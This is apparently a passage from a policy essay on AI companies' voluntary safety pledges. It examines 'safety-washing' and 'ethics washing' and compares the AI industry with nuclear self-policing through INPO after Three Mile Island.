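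Seele and Schultz pointed out that a biased or intrusive algorithm is harder to see than an oil spill, and that a company can change its product overnight with a software update. They also thought AI lacked the campaign groups and official watchdogs that scrutinize environmental claims. That difference has since narrowed, as groups such as METR and the Midas Project now examine what developers do. The article is conceptual, so it supports the view that AI companies can mislead people in familiar ways, but it can't show how often they do.

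Critics use the related term "ethics washing" for companies that publish principles or set up ethics boards to improve their image or avoid regulation. A contributor to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) sees value in this criticism but warns against "ethics bashing", which treats ethics itself as nothing more than corporate politics. The contributor recommends effective laws and outside checks to counter ethics washing. Readers of safety pledges could make a similar mistake if they dismiss a test result because the developer published it to look good, since the result may still be true.

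People worried about catastrophic risks from AI later applied the idea to safety. On a forum for such people, one writer described "safety-washing" as misleading others into thinking that a product is safe or that a company prioritises safety. A company might, for example, pick a convenient definition of safety or publicise a safety team that has little power. The writer listed possible harms, including a false sense of security, less incentive for companies to reduce real dangers, and people being misled into working for or funding harmful companies.

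A reader of the post objected that we can measure a company's emissions but don't know the right approach to AI safety. Critics might therefore make the charge of safety-washing against anyone who disagrees with them, such as a researcher who sincerely thinks that faulty medical systems are a more urgent danger than human extinction. One way to avoid this is to compare a company's actions with its own promises. If it promised to test whether its models could help people make biological weapons, outsiders can ask whether it ran those tests, even if they disagree about which danger matters most.

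"AI washing" usually refers to misleading claims about a company's AI capabilities or use, not its safety pledges. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) applies the term to companies that exaggerate their AI capabilities, for instance by relabelling ordinary software as "AI-powered". *AI-washing* (2025) also includes companies that play down their use of AI to avoid criticism. Dhanorkar's example of AI washing is Allbirds, a shoe company whose share price rose 600% after it announced a vague plan in April 2026 to move into AI.

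An investor who doubts a company's claim to have AI can ask what AI it has. A frontier developer plainly has AI, but may exaggerate how safe it is. Boasting about capability can even undermine a developer's safety claims, because the more its agents can do on their own, the more reason people have to worry about controlling them.

Elsayed's separate category of "ethics/trustwashing" is closer to safety pledges. The example is a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. The largest developers have written policies and boards, and some have let in outside evaluators, so few of their pledges are that empty. It is harder to tell whether those arrangements change what the developers do.

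### Why not compare AI with nuclear power?

Many AI governance researchers look to nuclear power instead. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear power as the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, because of nuclear power's potential for catastrophe. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw on aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* to argue that voluntary safety programmes can serve an important function in AI. The nuclear comparison seems more hopeful than the environmental one, because American nuclear companies did police one another.

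After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every plant about every two years. Its teams of about 20 include full-time inspectors and experts from other companies. INPO then grades the plants at a conference of chief executives, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had dealt with safety problems.

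INPO also has financial leverage. Trout explains that a company must belong to INPO to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer. The insurer uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can cost a company money as well as embarrass its chief executive.

American reactors performed much better by 2010 than in the 1980s, according to evidence that INPO's president, Jim Ellis, gave in 2010 to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). A typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible power in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

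These figures don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so researchers have no nonmembers to compare them with. The accident also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* notes. And a reactor that runs for more of the year earns more money, so companies had a commercial reason to prevent many of the faults that INPO looked for.

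Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, provides better evidence of INPO's influence. Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and presents INPO as a powerful force for change. But INPO's inspections did not prevent every serious lapse. In 1987 control room operators were caught sleeping at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel.

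AI developers share only some of the conditions in which INPO worked:

| Condition | American nuclear companies | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | They expected one accident to damage them all | A serious accident could damage them all, but customers can also switch to a competitor |
| Number of companies | 26 operated the country's 104 reactors at the time of the oil spill report | A handful build the most capable models |
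| Government permission | They need a licence, which the regulator can revoke | They need no licence to train or release a model in the United States |
| Competition | Regulation limited it | It is intense |
| Inspection | Experts from other companies help inspect every plant | Each developer negotiates access with its own evaluators |
| A common shock | Three Mile Island | Containment failures and the attack on Hugging Face, but no disaster that stopped the industry growing |

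The best argument for expecting AI developers to behave like nuclear companies is that they share a reputation. If one developer's agents cause a disaster, voters may demand limits on all of them. Trout warns that each developer would still be tempted to free-ride by cutting corners on safety. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum may be the beginning of a body like INPO, but that it has a very long way to go.

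Companies that share a reputation may also help one another hide problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both began to emerge. Trout reports that other nuclear companies pressed the two to settle out of court to avoid more bad publicity. INPO also keeps its peer reviews private. An AI version of INPO could make developers safer and still leave customers unable to tell which developers were keeping their promises.

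The nuclear companies did not act as soon as they shared a risk, either. A 1975 change in the law made them help pay for one another's worst accidents, but they had to pay only after an accident. According to Trout, they created an effective system of self-policing only after Three Mile Island. AI developers who discuss their common interest in safety will therefore not necessarily start inspecting one another.

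The regulator's power may be the most important missing condition. Trout describes a case in which INPO got two of a company's top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, called INPO a great success as a complement to government oversight, not a substitute for it. A similar body for AI would have no licensing authority to turn to if a developer ignored it.

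INPO's position is now less secure. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, which SEJ summarises under the same title, reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. It adds that an official named Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture in defending plans to reduce government inspections. If the government uses self-policing to justify inspecting less, it may remove some of the pressure that made self-policing work. AI developers, which are mostly young and compete fiercely, may have more in common with the start-ups than with the utilities that founded INPO.

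The nuclear case is also a single success, and people remember it partly because it succeeded. Responsible Care too followed a disaster and began with similar hopes, but studies of its effect on pollution found no clear benefit. The environmental evidence is therefore a better guide to what usually happens to voluntary pledges, while INPO helps identify what would have to change for AI pledges to do better.

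Some proposals would supply part of what is missing. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, wants the law to require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that they own together. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that developers would submit their models to this body for testing up to 30 days before release. A mutual insurer could charge careless developers more, and a supervised body could test every developer's models the same way. However, developers would still be competing far harder than the nuclear companies did.
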